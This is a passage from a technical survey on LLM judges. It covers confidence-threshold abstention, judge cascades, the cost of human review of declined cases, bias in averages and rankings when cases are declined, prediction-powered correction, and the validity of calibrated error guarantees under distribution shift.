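A threshold chosen from so few labels can also fail. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the same 96 pairs led to a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade scored 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs came from JudgeBench. For the live test, Li and colleagues used a stricter rule, which accepts a threshold only if a lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy is above −2 points. With about 100 labels, this rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

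A cascade can beat its last judge only on cases that an earlier judge gets right and the last one gets wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found few such cases. On JEV's most confident errors across seven sets of graded criteria, three fast, lower-priced language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. With thresholds chosen on separate data, no cascade that started with JEV beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points. On seven of nine datasets, though, a cascade matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost. Shared errors limit what a cascade can gain, but they also make it safer to keep JEV's confident verdicts, since the second judge would usually make the same mistakes.

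### More evidence

A stronger judge may not help if it lacks the relevant fact too. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (August 2026), Badshah and colleagues let the judge look the fact up. The judge first grades an answer from its own knowledge, and the system returns that verdict if the uncertainty is at or below a first threshold. Otherwise, a program searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt, and the judge grades the answer again. The system returns the new verdict if the uncertainty is at or below a second threshold. If not, the judge abstains.

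The judges were small open models from 2024 and 2025. With a target error rate of 20%, search raised coverage by very different amounts, depending on the judge, the questions and the model that wrote the answers.

| Judge and question set | Answers from Qwen3-8B | Answers from Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 87% → 100% | 84% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 7% → 82% | 22% → 47% |
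| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 40% → 85% | 2% → 27% |
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 4% → 100% | 5% → 35% |

Some of this gain doesn't come from the evidence. In one control, Badshah and colleagues used the second prompt without search results. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers on HotpotQA, coverage was 5% with the first prompt alone, 57% with the empty second prompt and 74% with search results, so about three-quarters of the gain came without evidence. The paper says that the controls reached at most 7%, but that is true only of those without the second prompt. A judge without evidence may mark more answers wrong, and those verdicts would often be correct if most of the answers were wrong. A team should try the empty prompt, and a rule that always answers "incorrect", before paying for searches.

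The procedure also picks the thresholds with the most coverage, regardless of how much searching they require. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B could cover 87% of answers without searching. With the chosen thresholds, it settled only about 45% without searching, and the program searched for the rest to reach 100% coverage.

### What the threshold search does to the guarantee

The exact binomial bound is valid for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. But Badshah and colleagues try every combination of the uncertainty values found in the calibration set, up to a million pairs for 1,000 items, and keep the passing pair with the highest coverage. Each test uses the full δ = 0.05, and the pairs are not tested in a fixed order, so the proof does not limit the chance that the chosen pair passed by luck.

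The average error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration. As with the budget rule, though, an average can't confirm a guarantee about individual runs.

An appendix gives a valid version that divides δ by the number of pairs. For a 10% target and a million pairs, this raises the smallest error-free sample that can pass from 29 items to 160. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers with a 20% target, the correction had these effects.

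| Question set | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 100% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | 100% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 82% | 5% |

The correction is far stricter than necessary because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same items. It is simpler to choose one pair on half of the calibration set and test only that pair on the other half, with the full δ. This halves the sample for the test but needs no correction.

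### More judges

The panel-selection method of Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, also takes each judge's price into account. Let g(j | S) be the fall in squared prediction error when judge j joins a panel S, measured on examples kept apart from the fitting. The judge joins only if

g(j | S) − λc_j > τ,

where c_j is the price of a call, λ is the weight given to price, and τ is the smallest worthwhile gain (usually 0.005). The method adds the best candidate, measures the others again, and stops when none passes. It then repeats the search within each kind of input to find specialists. A team must be able to identify the kind of input before calling the specialist, as with a declared scope.

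One test of the rule added four exact copies of one judge to the seven available for LLMBar. The rule ignored them. But the copies raised the squared error from 0.206 to 0.286 for a method that called every judge and weighted each by its estimated reliability, because the copied judge now had five votes.

The best value of τ depended on the dataset. On LLMBar, raising it to 0.02 cut the average number of calls from 3.5 to 2.0 and improved accuracy from 73.3% to 74.4%. On a set of mathematical explanations, the same change cut calls from 2.9 to 1.3 but lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 63.7%. The choice of specialists was also unstable. The specialists that Zhu and colleagues list as examples appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data, so a team should repeat the selection several times before relying on one.

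They also compared the method with a cascade that calls the next judge whenever the current one's confidence is low. On LLMBar, the selected panel had a lower squared error than the cascade (0.188 against 0.211) but made about one more call per item. On difficult mathematics problems, the cascade did slightly better at about the same cost. Specialists seem most useful when a judge's failures fall into groups that a team can recognise beforehand.

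The selected panel returns a prediction for every item, with no guaranteed limit on the error rate. To add a guarantee, a team can treat the panel's combined prediction as one judge's confidence score and use fresh labels to calibrate a threshold for abstaining.

### A person

Sending declined cases to people raises coverage to 100%, but the overall error rate then depends on the reviewers as well:

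coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' error rate.

If a judge decides 80% of cases with a 5% error rate and human reviewers decide the rest with a 20% error rate, the overall error rate is 8%. The reviewers make half of the errors, although they decide only a fifth of the cases.

Human reviewers may well make more errors on the cases the judge declines than on others. In Jung and colleagues' study, the average share of annotators who chose the majority's answer was 0.815 on declined pairs and 0.902 on the rest. If those figures were each person's chance of being right, and errors were independent, a majority of three people would be right about 91% of the time on a declined pair. A declined pair would therefore need three reviewers, at three times the price, to be judged roughly as reliably as one reviewer judges any other pair.

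Hard cases take longer, too. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, but skipping all of them would save only about 43% of reading time. (The tag itself may also have led radiologists to read faster.)

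*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes a larger saving in sorting wildlife photographs. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. The paper estimates that deferring 1% of images would reduce people's work from 302 hours a month to about 3. The 302 hours allows 10 seconds for every image, but the paper says that easy images take one second, so reviewing everything would take about 33 hours. The deferred 1% would then account for roughly 9% of the work, and the saving would still be about 90%. People had mislabelled about 11% of the test images, so a team should check that its reviewers are more accurate than the judge on the cases they receive.

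The mix of cases sent to reviewers can affect their judgments. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports an experiment with 226 participants and 33,900 observations, in which some people received too many cases from one class and others received a more balanced set. The results challenge the common assumption that people's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases a system defers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a set of examinations with far more cancers than usual. Radiologists working without AI caught markedly more of the cancers than the original screening had, but they raised more false alarms. The artificial setting may explain part of that difference. Adding some cases that the judge decided confidently would make the reviewers' queue more balanced and provide a check on the judge.

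The choice of reviewer also depends on workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as rising with practice and then falling with fatigue, so each case sent to a person affects whom to ask next. It cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical.

### No verdict

Leaving a declined case undecided requires no further work, and the guarantee on the other verdicts still holds. This works when no single case matters. For example, a team picking training examples from a large pool can drop the doubtful ones, although the remaining examples will be easier than the original pool. Some uses need a decision on every case, such as whether to publish an answer, and there this approach doesn't work.

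### A budget for 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs of responses to compare. The JEV cascade costs 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra, and both have the error rates Li and colleagues measured. Suppose also that GPT-6 is unsure about 1,000 of the pairs it receives and would get 350 of them wrong. Reviewers earn $15 an hour, the rate Jung and colleagues paid, and spend four minutes on each of these pairs, so a review costs $1. Each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others.

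| Plan | Cost | Wrong verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 on every pair | $122 | 750 | 0 |
| JEV, then GPT-6 | $50 | 660 | 0 |
| The same, but abstain on the 1,000 | $50 | 310 | 1,000 |
| The same, with one reviewer for the 1,000 | $1,050 | 510 | 0 |
| The same, with a majority of three reviewers | $3,050 | 414 | 0 |

The first reviewer prevents 150 errors for $1,000, or about $7 each. The second and third prevent another 96 for $2,000, or about $21 each. Someone who values an avoided error at $10 should therefore pay for one reviewer but not three. If reviewers were wrong on 35% of these pairs, as GPT-6 is, a single reviewer would prevent no errors.

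The budget should also include calibration labels. If three people label each of 500 pairs at 50 cents a label, the calibration set costs $750, fifteen times as much as running the cascade.

When people review the declined cases, the price of the judges hardly matters. Running GPT-6 on all 10,000 pairs instead of using the cascade would cost an extra $72, the price of 72 human reviews. A more expensive judge is therefore worth paying for if it meets the same error target and declines even 100 fewer pairs, or 1% of the total.

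## Can averages and rankings be computed when some cases are declined?

Teams often run a judge over thousands of answers only to learn what share are correct, or which of two systems answers better. If the judge abstains on some answers, the average of its verdicts describes only the answers it judged. This matches the average over all answers only if the declined answers would have the same average as the judged ones.

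Let φ be coverage, μ₁ the pass rate (the share of answers that are correct) on covered cases, and μ₀ the pass rate on declined cases. The pass rate over all cases is

μ = φμ₁ + (1 − φ)μ₀,

so the error from using the covered cases alone is

μ₁ − μ = (1 − φ)(μ₁ − μ₀).

An average computed only on covered cases differs from the average over all cases by the share of cases declined, multiplied by the difference between the covered and declined groups' averages. With 70% coverage and pass rates of 88% for covered cases and 55% for declined ones, the covered-only figure is about 10 points too high. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind doesn't reduce this error.

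### Declined cases are not a random sample

A judge with a confidence threshold abstains where it is unsure, so the pairs it declines usually differ from the pairs it judges. In the study by Jung and colleagues, people agreed with each other less on the declined pairs (0.815 against 0.902). But the declined and judged pairs did not differ significantly in the difference in length between the two responses or in how much wording the responses shared. Reweighting the judged pairs to match the declined ones on those features therefore wouldn't correct the average.

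Agreement between people doesn't measure how good the systems are, so it doesn't show which way dropping cases would move an average. For win rates, dropping the pairs people disagree on probably exaggerates the gap between systems, because people tend to split when two responses are about equally good. Suppose the judge covers only the clear pairs, which make up 80% of the total. If a system wins 70% of the clear pairs and 52% of the close ones, its win rate is 70% on the covered pairs and 66.4% on all pairs.

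Refusals can be just as uneven. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judges which of two passages from a COVID-19 collection better answered a query. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the calls and gave unreadable output on a further 22.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and the other 23 refused none. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that the items lost this way are likely to be the sensitive ones, so an evaluation can appear sound even though the judge never ruled on part of the material.

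Evaluations commonly drop declined cases and publish the abstention rate beside the score. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle both text and images, does this in an experiment where judges could answer "N/A". Some judges declined more than half of the samples in one category, while LLaVA-Critic declined few. Readers can see from the abstention rates that the scores cover different subsets, but reporting the rates doesn't make the scores comparable.

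### Two systems with unequal coverage

Suppose a judge marks the answers of systems X and Y to the same 1,000 questions, and every verdict it returns is right.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Pass rate on covered answers | 80% | 85% |
| Known passes, as a share of all answers | 72% | 51% |
| Declined | 10% | 40% |
| Possible pass rate on all answers | 72% to 82% | 51% to 91% |

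The covered-only figures put Y ahead by five points. The last row gives worst-case bounds, which come from counting every declined answer first as a fail and then as a pass:

φμ₁ ≤ μ ≤ φμ₁ + (1 − φ).

The true difference could be anything from Y leading by 19 points to X leading by 31, so the order is open.

Worst-case bounds need no assumption about the declined cases, but they are as wide as the share declined. For Sonnet's verdicts in *JudgeSense*, refusals and unreadable outputs together would make them 47 points wide. The bounds work well when coverage is high. If the judge covered 95% of both systems' answers and passed 90% of one's and 80% of the other's, the ranges would be 85.5% to 90.5% and 76% to 81%. These don't overlap, so the first system would rank higher. Errors in the returned verdicts widen the range further. If up to 5% of the verdicts could be wrong, X's range would run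 from 67.5% to 86.5%, and sampling error would widen it more.

A team can also calculate how high the pass rate on declined answers must be for Y to win. If that rate is r for both systems, X's total is 0.72 + 0.1r and Y's is 0.51 + 0.4r, so Y is ahead only if r is above 70%. Many teams would guess that r is lower and choose X, since the declined answers are the ones that were hard to judge, and Y's covered answers pass only 85% of the time. That guess can't be checked from the verdicts, which don't include the declined answers.

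The other quick remedy is to compare the systems only on questions where the judge covered both answers. Suppose there are 550 of these, and X passes 88% of them and Y passes 86%. X is now ahead because the comparison leaves out 350 questions on which the judge declined Y's answer and X passed only 67%. This is an improvement, since both systems are scored on the same questions.

The common subset has its own bias, because a system's answers help determine which questions stay in it. If Y writes confused answers to hard questions and the judge declines them, those questions drop out and Y isn't penalized for them. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the same problem in their experiment, where rewording an instruction could change whether a judge answered. They report worst-case bounds, results on the common subset, and a harsh version that counts every refusal against the judge. The common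 subset also shrinks as systems are added. If the judge covers 90% of the questions for each of ten systems, and its abstentions are independent, only about 35% of the questions remain.

### Inferring the missing scores from the others

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats abstentions as missing data in order to estimate how well a classifier would have scored if it had not been allowed to abstain. For a judge, this score is its full-coverage accuracy. A team that runs its own judge can measure it directly, but a customer who sees only the verdicts a provider releases has to estimate it.

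In one simulation, two classifiers had accuracies of 86% and 81% on the inputs they covered, but 86% and 74% on all inputs. Comparing them only on covered inputs therefore understated the 12-point gap by more than half.

Choe and colleagues show that the full score can be estimated if every kind of input has some chance of getting a verdict. Let V be 1 when the classifier releases its prediction and 0 when it abstains, e(x) the probability of release for input x, S the score of the prediction, and m(x) the expected score at x. The estimate is the average over all inputs of

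m(x) + (V / e(x)) · (S − m(x)).

The first part predicts the score from similar inputs that did get a verdict. The second part corrects the prediction wherever a real score is available, giving more weight to kinds of input that seldom get a verdict. If the classifier releases a verdict for only one in five inputs of a certain kind, each input with a verdict counts five times.

Both m and e have to be estimated. The method is called "doubly robust" because its error depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates, so neither has to be very accurate. With 2,000 inputs and random forests (a flexible learning method) for both estimates, the method's 95% intervals missed the true difference between the two classifiers 5% of the time, as intended. Intervals based only on the prediction m(x) missed it 64% of the time. With linear models instead of random forests, even the doubly robust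 intervals missed it every time, because a linear model couldn't describe where the classifiers abstained.

A judge's confidence threshold, however, is not random. Every input below it has e(x) = 0, so no released verdict resembles the declined ones, and the customer would see the same results whether the judge was right or wrong on all of them. A provider could fix this by releasing a random tenth of the verdicts below the threshold, clearly marked as unreliable. A team that wants to know about the systems being judged would do better to have people label a random sample of the declined cases.

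### Labelling a sample of the declined cases

Suppose the judge covers 700 of 1,000 answers and passes 88% of them. The team draws 100 of the 300 declined answers at random, and people pass 55 of these. Weighting each group by its size gives

0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.781,

so the estimated pass rate is 78.1%. This is a stratified estimate, with the covered and declined cases as the two strata.

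Its standard error has three sources. Let n be the number of answers and m the number of human labels.

- The covered pass rate comes from φn verdicts, so its variance is μ₁(1 − μ₁)/(φn). It has weight φ in the estimate, which multiplies the variance by φ².
- The declined pass rate comes from m labels, so its variance is μ₀(1 − μ₀)/m, multiplied by (1 − φ)².
- Coverage would differ in another sample. Its variance is φ(1 − φ)/n, and a change in coverage moves the estimate by μ₁ − μ₀ times as much.

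Adding them gives

SE² = φμ₁(1 − μ₁)/n + (1 − φ)²μ₀(1 − μ₀)/m + φ(1 − φ)(μ₁ − μ₀)²/n.

In the example this is 0.000074 + 0.000223 + 0.000023 = 0.000320, so the standard error is 1.8 points and the 95% interval runs from about 74.6% to 81.6%. The 100 human labels account for 70% of the variance, so more labels would help more than more verdicts. Labelling all 300 declined answers would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points, the same as for 1,000 reference labels. (If the team cares only about these particular 1,000 answers, the first and third terms disappear, the second shrinks by a third, and the standard error is 1.2 points.)

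The sample has to be random. If reviewers skip the answers they find confusing, they bring back the problem the sample was meant to solve.

The formula also assumes that the judge's covered verdicts are right. If the judge passes 88% of the covered answers but only 84% should pass, the estimate is 2.8 points too high, and the standard error does not reflect this error. The bias can't exceed coverage times selective risk, so limiting selective risk also limits the bias. The bias will be smaller than this bound if wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel. Measuring it requires labeling some covered answers too.

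### Scoring everything and correcting the average

If a team is already labelling both the cases the judge decides and the cases it declines, a judge used only for averages should arguably rule on every case. Even if it is wrong on many individual answers, its average can still be good once the team uses a labelled sample to estimate the overall error and correct for it.

The standard method is prediction-powered inference. The judge marks all n answers, and people label a random sample of m more, which the judge marks as well. Write Ŷ for the judge's verdict and Y for the reference label, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The estimate is

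μ̂ = (1/n) Σ Ŷᵢ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ).

The first sum is the judge's pass rate on the n answers, and the second is its average error on the labelled ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any n and m, however poor the judge. If p is the judge's pass rate, ε its error rate and b its average error (wrong passes minus wrong fails, as a share of all answers), the paper's variance formula amounts to

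p(1 − p)/n + (ε − b²)/m.

Suppose the judge above has to rule on all 1,000 answers and passes 83% of them. On 100 labelled answers, it wrongly passes nine and wrongly fails four, so b is 0.05 and the corrected pass rate is 78%, with a standard error of 3.8 points. Using the 100 labels alone would give a standard error of 4.1 points, so adding the judge's verdicts reduces it by only 0.3 points.

This is because the correction adds noise. With enough verdicts, the judge helps only if ε − b² is smaller than the variance of the labels, μ(1 − μ), which is 0.17 here, so an unbiased judge with a 20% error rate would make the estimate worse. A refinement, PPI++, deals with this by multiplying the judge's verdicts in both sums by a weight λ between 0 and 1. The data determine λ, which is near 0 for a useless judge and near 1 for an accurate one. In the example, the best λ is about 0.6, and the standard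 error falls to 3.4 points.

The split into covered and declined cases is still useful because it shows where the judge is wrong more often. Suppose the judge's error rate is 5% on the covered answers and 32% on the rest. The team could use 50 labels to correct the judge within the covered group and the other 50 to estimate results for the declined group without the judge.

| How the team uses 100 labels | Standard error | Assumes covered verdicts are right |
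|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, spread over all answers | 4.1 points | No |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.8 points | No |
| The same with λ = 0.6 | 3.4 points | No |
| 50 labels in each group, correcting only the covered verdicts | 3.2 points | No |
| All 100 labels on declined answers | 1.8 points | Yes |

The last row looks far better than the others only because it leaves out the judge's errors on 70% of the answers. It is a reasonable choice when an earlier test has shown that those errors are rare.

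*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt that no correction can reduce the number of reference labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates. In the example, 100 labels plus the judge are as useful as about 148 labels alone, a saving of about a third. The limit matters most at the frontier, where the newest system may well be better than any available judge.

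*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software library called evalstats, notes earlier evidence that the method sometimes does worse than ignoring the judge when there are very few labels. The library therefore reports no judge-based statistics below 15 labelled items. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real effect, its nine corrected tests kept their false-alarm rates under control. Fifteen labels are still seldom enough to learn much, and in the example they would leave a standard error of about nine points.

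### When a judge favours one system

It is tempting to think that a ranking needs no correction, because a judge that is too lenient is too lenient with everyone. This is true if its errors are the same for every system. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge passes and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it fails. A system with true pass rate μ gets a measured one of

p = μq₁ + (1 − μ)(1 − q₀),

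which rises with μ as long as q₁ + q₀ is above 1. If both systems have the same q₁ and q₀, the better one comes out ahead.

But suppose the true pass rates are 80% and 78%, and the second system's wrong answers are more persuasive. The judge passes 95% of correct answers from both systems, but it rejects 90% of the first system's wrong answers and only 70% of the second's. The measured pass rates are 78.0% and 80.7%, so the order is reversed even though the judge is right on about 92% of the answers.

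*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that in pairwise comparisons, a response's quality is perfectly confounded with the judge's preference for its presentation. A response may win because it is better or because it is longer, and the judge's verdicts alone can't distinguish the two. Separating them takes reference labels or an assumption. Among the fifteen judges tested, the cheap ones strongly preferred wordy responses and the frontier ones had no such preference, so a team should test its own judge instead of applying a standard correction.

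The same risk arises when a team reuses one correction for several systems. The team might fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected reference labels using one system's answers, then apply it to the others without labelling more answers. The curve may not transfer, so the team should audit it by labelling some answers from each new system and averaging the difference between label and prediction. Suppose the curve predicts an average of 0.74 for a new system, but 100 labels are on average 0.14 lower than predicted, with a standard error of 0.04. The team should not publish 0.74, but it can use those labels to correct the figure or decline to report an average for that system. It may still be able to report a rank. For example, if the system was already in last place, a downward correction leaves it there.

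Passing the audit is weaker evidence, because overrated long answers and underrated short ones can cancel out in the average. With 50 labels, the standard error in this example would be nearly 0.06, so a bias of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed.

### Keeping weak judges

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) makes a similar argument for keeping every judge on a panel and using labelled examples to learn how informative each vote is, although the usual advice is to keep only the best judges. In theory, extra votes can't hurt an ideal predictor, which can ignore them. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the predictor can reverse its votes, and only a judge at exactly 50% adds nothing. The predictor outputs a probability for every item, and if these are well calibrated, their average estimates the pass rate or win rate without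 dropping any case.

Li tested this on four benchmarks using negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the right answers get higher probabilities. On RewardBench 2, it was 0.006 for the full panel of 174 reward models and 0.013 for the best five. Before the final calibration step, dropping weak judges was better. On JudgeBench, the best three judges were right on 80.3% of pairs, while all 38 together were right on 73.9%.

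These penalties are too low to be believable. On JudgeBench the full panel's calibrated penalty was 0.016, so the right answer typically got a probability of about 98%. The calibration step only rescales the panel's combined score, and rescaling a score that picks the wrong answer in a quarter of pairs can't normally make it almost perfect. The data may have recorded the right answer under the same label in nearly every pair, which would let the calibration step learn to predict that label however the judges voted. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these numbers, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

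The theory also concerns an ideal predictor that knows each judge's reliability. In practice, a team has to estimate a weight for each judge, so with few labels it may do better with a small panel. Li recommends filtering out judges whose output is often unreadable or that consistently perform below chance.

### Verdicts, averages and rankings

The best method depends on what the team will do with the result.

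| Aim | What the judge should do | Where reference labels help most |
|---|---|---|
| Act on single verdicts | Abstain below a tested threshold | The calibration set |
| Estimate one system's average | Rule on everything, with a correction | A random sample of all cases, with extra labels where the judge errs most |
| Rank several systems | Rule on every system's answers to the same questions | The same questions for every system |

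Correcting an average doesn't help with individual verdicts. Knowing that a judge is five points too lenient overall doesn't tell someone deciding whether to publish one answer if that answer was wrongly passed.

A judge that would have to abstain often to give reliable verdicts may still rank systems well, provided its errors don't favour one of them. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites work on 48 judge set-ups in which the quality of single verdicts and the quality of the resulting rankings could diverge. Another result it cites, on ranking texts, suggests this is partly because judges disagree mostly on pairs that are close in quality, where mistakes have little effect on the order.

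For a ranking, using the same questions for every system lets the team correct the difference between two systems directly, and any leniency that applies equally to both cancels out. Separating two close systems still takes many human labels. If the judge errs on 13% of each system's answers, independently, the difference between its two errors on a question has a variance of about 0.25. For a three-point lead to equal two standard errors, people must label both systems' answers to about 1,100 questions, even if the judge has marked an unlimited number.

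A team with more than one aim can run the judge on every case, return only the verdicts above the threshold, and keep the withheld ones for the corrected average.

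## When does a tested scope stop being valid?

A tested error rate describes one judge on one kind of data. It carries over to later verdicts only under certain conditions.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| New inputs resemble the calibration items | A newer system starts writing the answers |
| The calibration set contains every kind of input the judge will receive | The team removed the pairs that people called tied |
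| Only the average error rate matters | The judge does much worse on one group |
| Nobody optimises outputs against the judge | A developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts |
| The judge stays the same | The provider updates the model |

### New systems and new data

Teams often calibrate a judge on answers from existing systems and then use it on answers from new ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by splitting Chatbot Arena so that no system had responses in both parts. They calibrated their cascade on one part and tested it on the other, repeating this 1,000 times with δ = 0.10.

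| Target agreement | Average agreement | Coverage | Runs on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The cascade met every target in more than 90% of runs, but with less coverage than in the main experiment (55.4% compared with 63.2% at the 85% target). The shift was mild, though, because the split was random. In practice, the test systems are usually systematically newer or better than the calibration systems. The averages are also surprisingly close to the targets, so unless there is a reporting error, the runs that missed probably missed by a wide margin, which the guarantee allows.

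Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, moved a threshold much further. Their judge is a small model that scores answers to questions about images. It is shown which parts of the image the answering model zoomed in on, and it scores whether the answer is right, whether those were the right parts to zoom in on, and whether they support the answer. They trained the judge on one open model's answers, chose a threshold on one set of questions, and applied it unchanged to five other sets answered by OpenAI's o3. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and an abstention scored zero. The average score was 12.2% of the maximum, against 6.6% for a judge trained only on whether answers were right.

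That comparison leaves out the option of never abstaining, but o3's reported accuracy is enough to calculate it.

| Question set | o3's accuracy | Score with the transferred threshold | Score if o3 answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 85.9% | 15.6 | 57.7 |
| HR-Bench-8k | 82.0% | 17.9 | 46.0 |
| AdVQA | 72.4% | 14.3 | 17.2 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 58.7% | 7.0 | −23.9 |
| VizWiz | 46.9% | 6.3 | −59.3 |
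| Average | | 12.2 | 7.5 |

The threshold prevented heavy losses on the two hardest sets, but on the two easiest it was far too strict and rejected answers that were mostly right. Rodriguez and Rohrbach didn't test whether a target error rate still held after the move.

In both experiments the mix of inputs changed. If the chance p(x) of a right verdict on any given input stays the same, statisticians call this covariate shift. The best order in which to accept inputs is then unchanged, because it depends only on p(x). Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, write this order as a likelihood ratio,

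s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c describes the inputs a classifier gets right and p_w those it gets wrong. By a classical result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other score lets through fewer errors while keeping the same share of right answers. One of their estimates compares an input's distance from nearby examples that the classifier got right with its distance from nearby examples that it got wrong.

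Heng and Soh tested this on seven sets of images, most of them shifted versions of ImageNet. Label probability gave an average AURC, multiplied by 100, of 8.43. Combining the distance estimate with the gap between the classifier's two highest raw scores lowered it to 5.01, but the gap alone lowered it to 5.67, so most of the gain came from the gap. On shifted Amazon reviews, the best combination improved AURC only from 13.9 to 13.6. Heng and Soh left large language models to future work. A better ranking also doesn't control the error rate, because selective risk is an average over the accepted inputs and changes with their mix.

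### Reweighting the calibration set

Suppose a threshold accepts 320 easy calibration items, with 16 errors, and 80 hard ones, with 24 errors. The selective risk is 40/400, or 10%. If half of the inputs it accepts in use are hard, the risk will be 17.5%, even though the judge's error rates on easy and hard items haven't changed.

Reweighting can reveal this without new labels. Each calibration item gets a weight w, which is how common inputs like it are in use divided by how common they are in the calibration set. The estimated selective risk is then

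Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

summed over the accepted items. Easy items get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the estimate is

(0.625 × 16 + 2.5 × 24) / (0.625 × 320 + 2.5 × 80) = 70/400 = 17.5%.

The estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on the 80 hard items. By a standard approximation, (Σw)²/Σw², the 400 items are worth about 256 equally weighted ones. The exact binomial bound also no longer applies. Aldirawi and colleagues extend their own bound to weighted data, but its slack grows in proportion to the largest weight, so rare inputs that become common require a much larger calibration set. Their result doesn't cover unbounded weights, and they leave open what happens when the team has to estimate the weights.

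Reweighting cannot help in some cases:

- The calibration set has no inputs of the new kind. If it contains no Welsh answers, there is nothing to weight.
- The relation between inputs and errors has changed, because the judge is different or people apply a new standard. The certificate that Lu and colleagues withdrew failed when they moved a threshold from one version of the reference labels to another.
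- Nobody can estimate the weights well. Counting easy and hard items is simple, but free text varies in far too many ways to count.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines the last problem for systems that must answer at least a set share of new questions while keeping their error rate below a target. It proves that if a team knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can certify both requirements in general, however much data it has. In 1,024 simulated settings, the paper's procedure certified 583 when it had exact weights, but only 8 when it used estimated weights with an allowance for estimation error. None of these certified settings had a violation. A simpler method that treated estimated weights as exact violated the requirements significantly often in 662 settings. The paper's procedure certified nothing when the researchers tried to transfer a certificate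 from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to questions about news stories.

Labelling a few hundred new items is usually easier than estimating weights this well. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which proposes an abstention method for decision-only judges, cites evidence that guarantees fail on shifted data unless someone verifies them again.

### Pairs that people call tied

In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues removed tied pairs, on which people expressed no preference, before they drew their calibration and test sets. Jung and colleagues also left ties out of their tests of confidence scores, and of the three datasets they used for the full procedure, only Auto-J has a "tie" label. A guarantee calibrated without ties covers only pairs on which people have a preference, but a user can't limit new data to those pairs, because only human labels show which pairs are tied.

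Suppose 200 of 1,000 new pairs are tied. The judge returns verdicts on 480 of the other 800 and gets 48 wrong, which matches the 10% error rate it was calibrated for. It also picks a winner in 60 of the tied pairs. If picking a winner in a tied pair counts as an error, 108 of its 540 verdicts are wrong, or 20%.

The remedy is to keep the ties in the calibration set and decide beforehand how to score them. This will probably reduce coverage. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people on 63.2% of pairs on Auto-J, compared with about 78% on Chatbot Arena. Jung and colleagues suggest the extra tie label as a possible reason. Their procedure still met an 80% agreement target on Auto-J, but only by declining to judge more than half of the pairs.

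Filtering can also remove the cases that would show whether abstaining works. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes a system that reads the records attached to a case and either names the reason for the case's outcome or abstains by returning nothing. The evaluation data excluded every case whose correct label was "not determinable", where abstaining is right. On such data every abstention looks like a missed answer, so a risk-coverage curve would have been misleading. Wu therefore published no curve and made no claim about the benefit of abstaining.

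### Errors within groups

An overall limit on selective risk allows a high error rate in a small group. Abstaining can also widen the gap in error rates between groups, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed for ordinary classifiers. The same can happen with a judge.

| | Right, all items | Right, items above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 810 of 900 (90%) | 679 of 700 (97%) |
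| Smaller group | 70 of 100 (70%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Both | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 712 of 750 (95%) |

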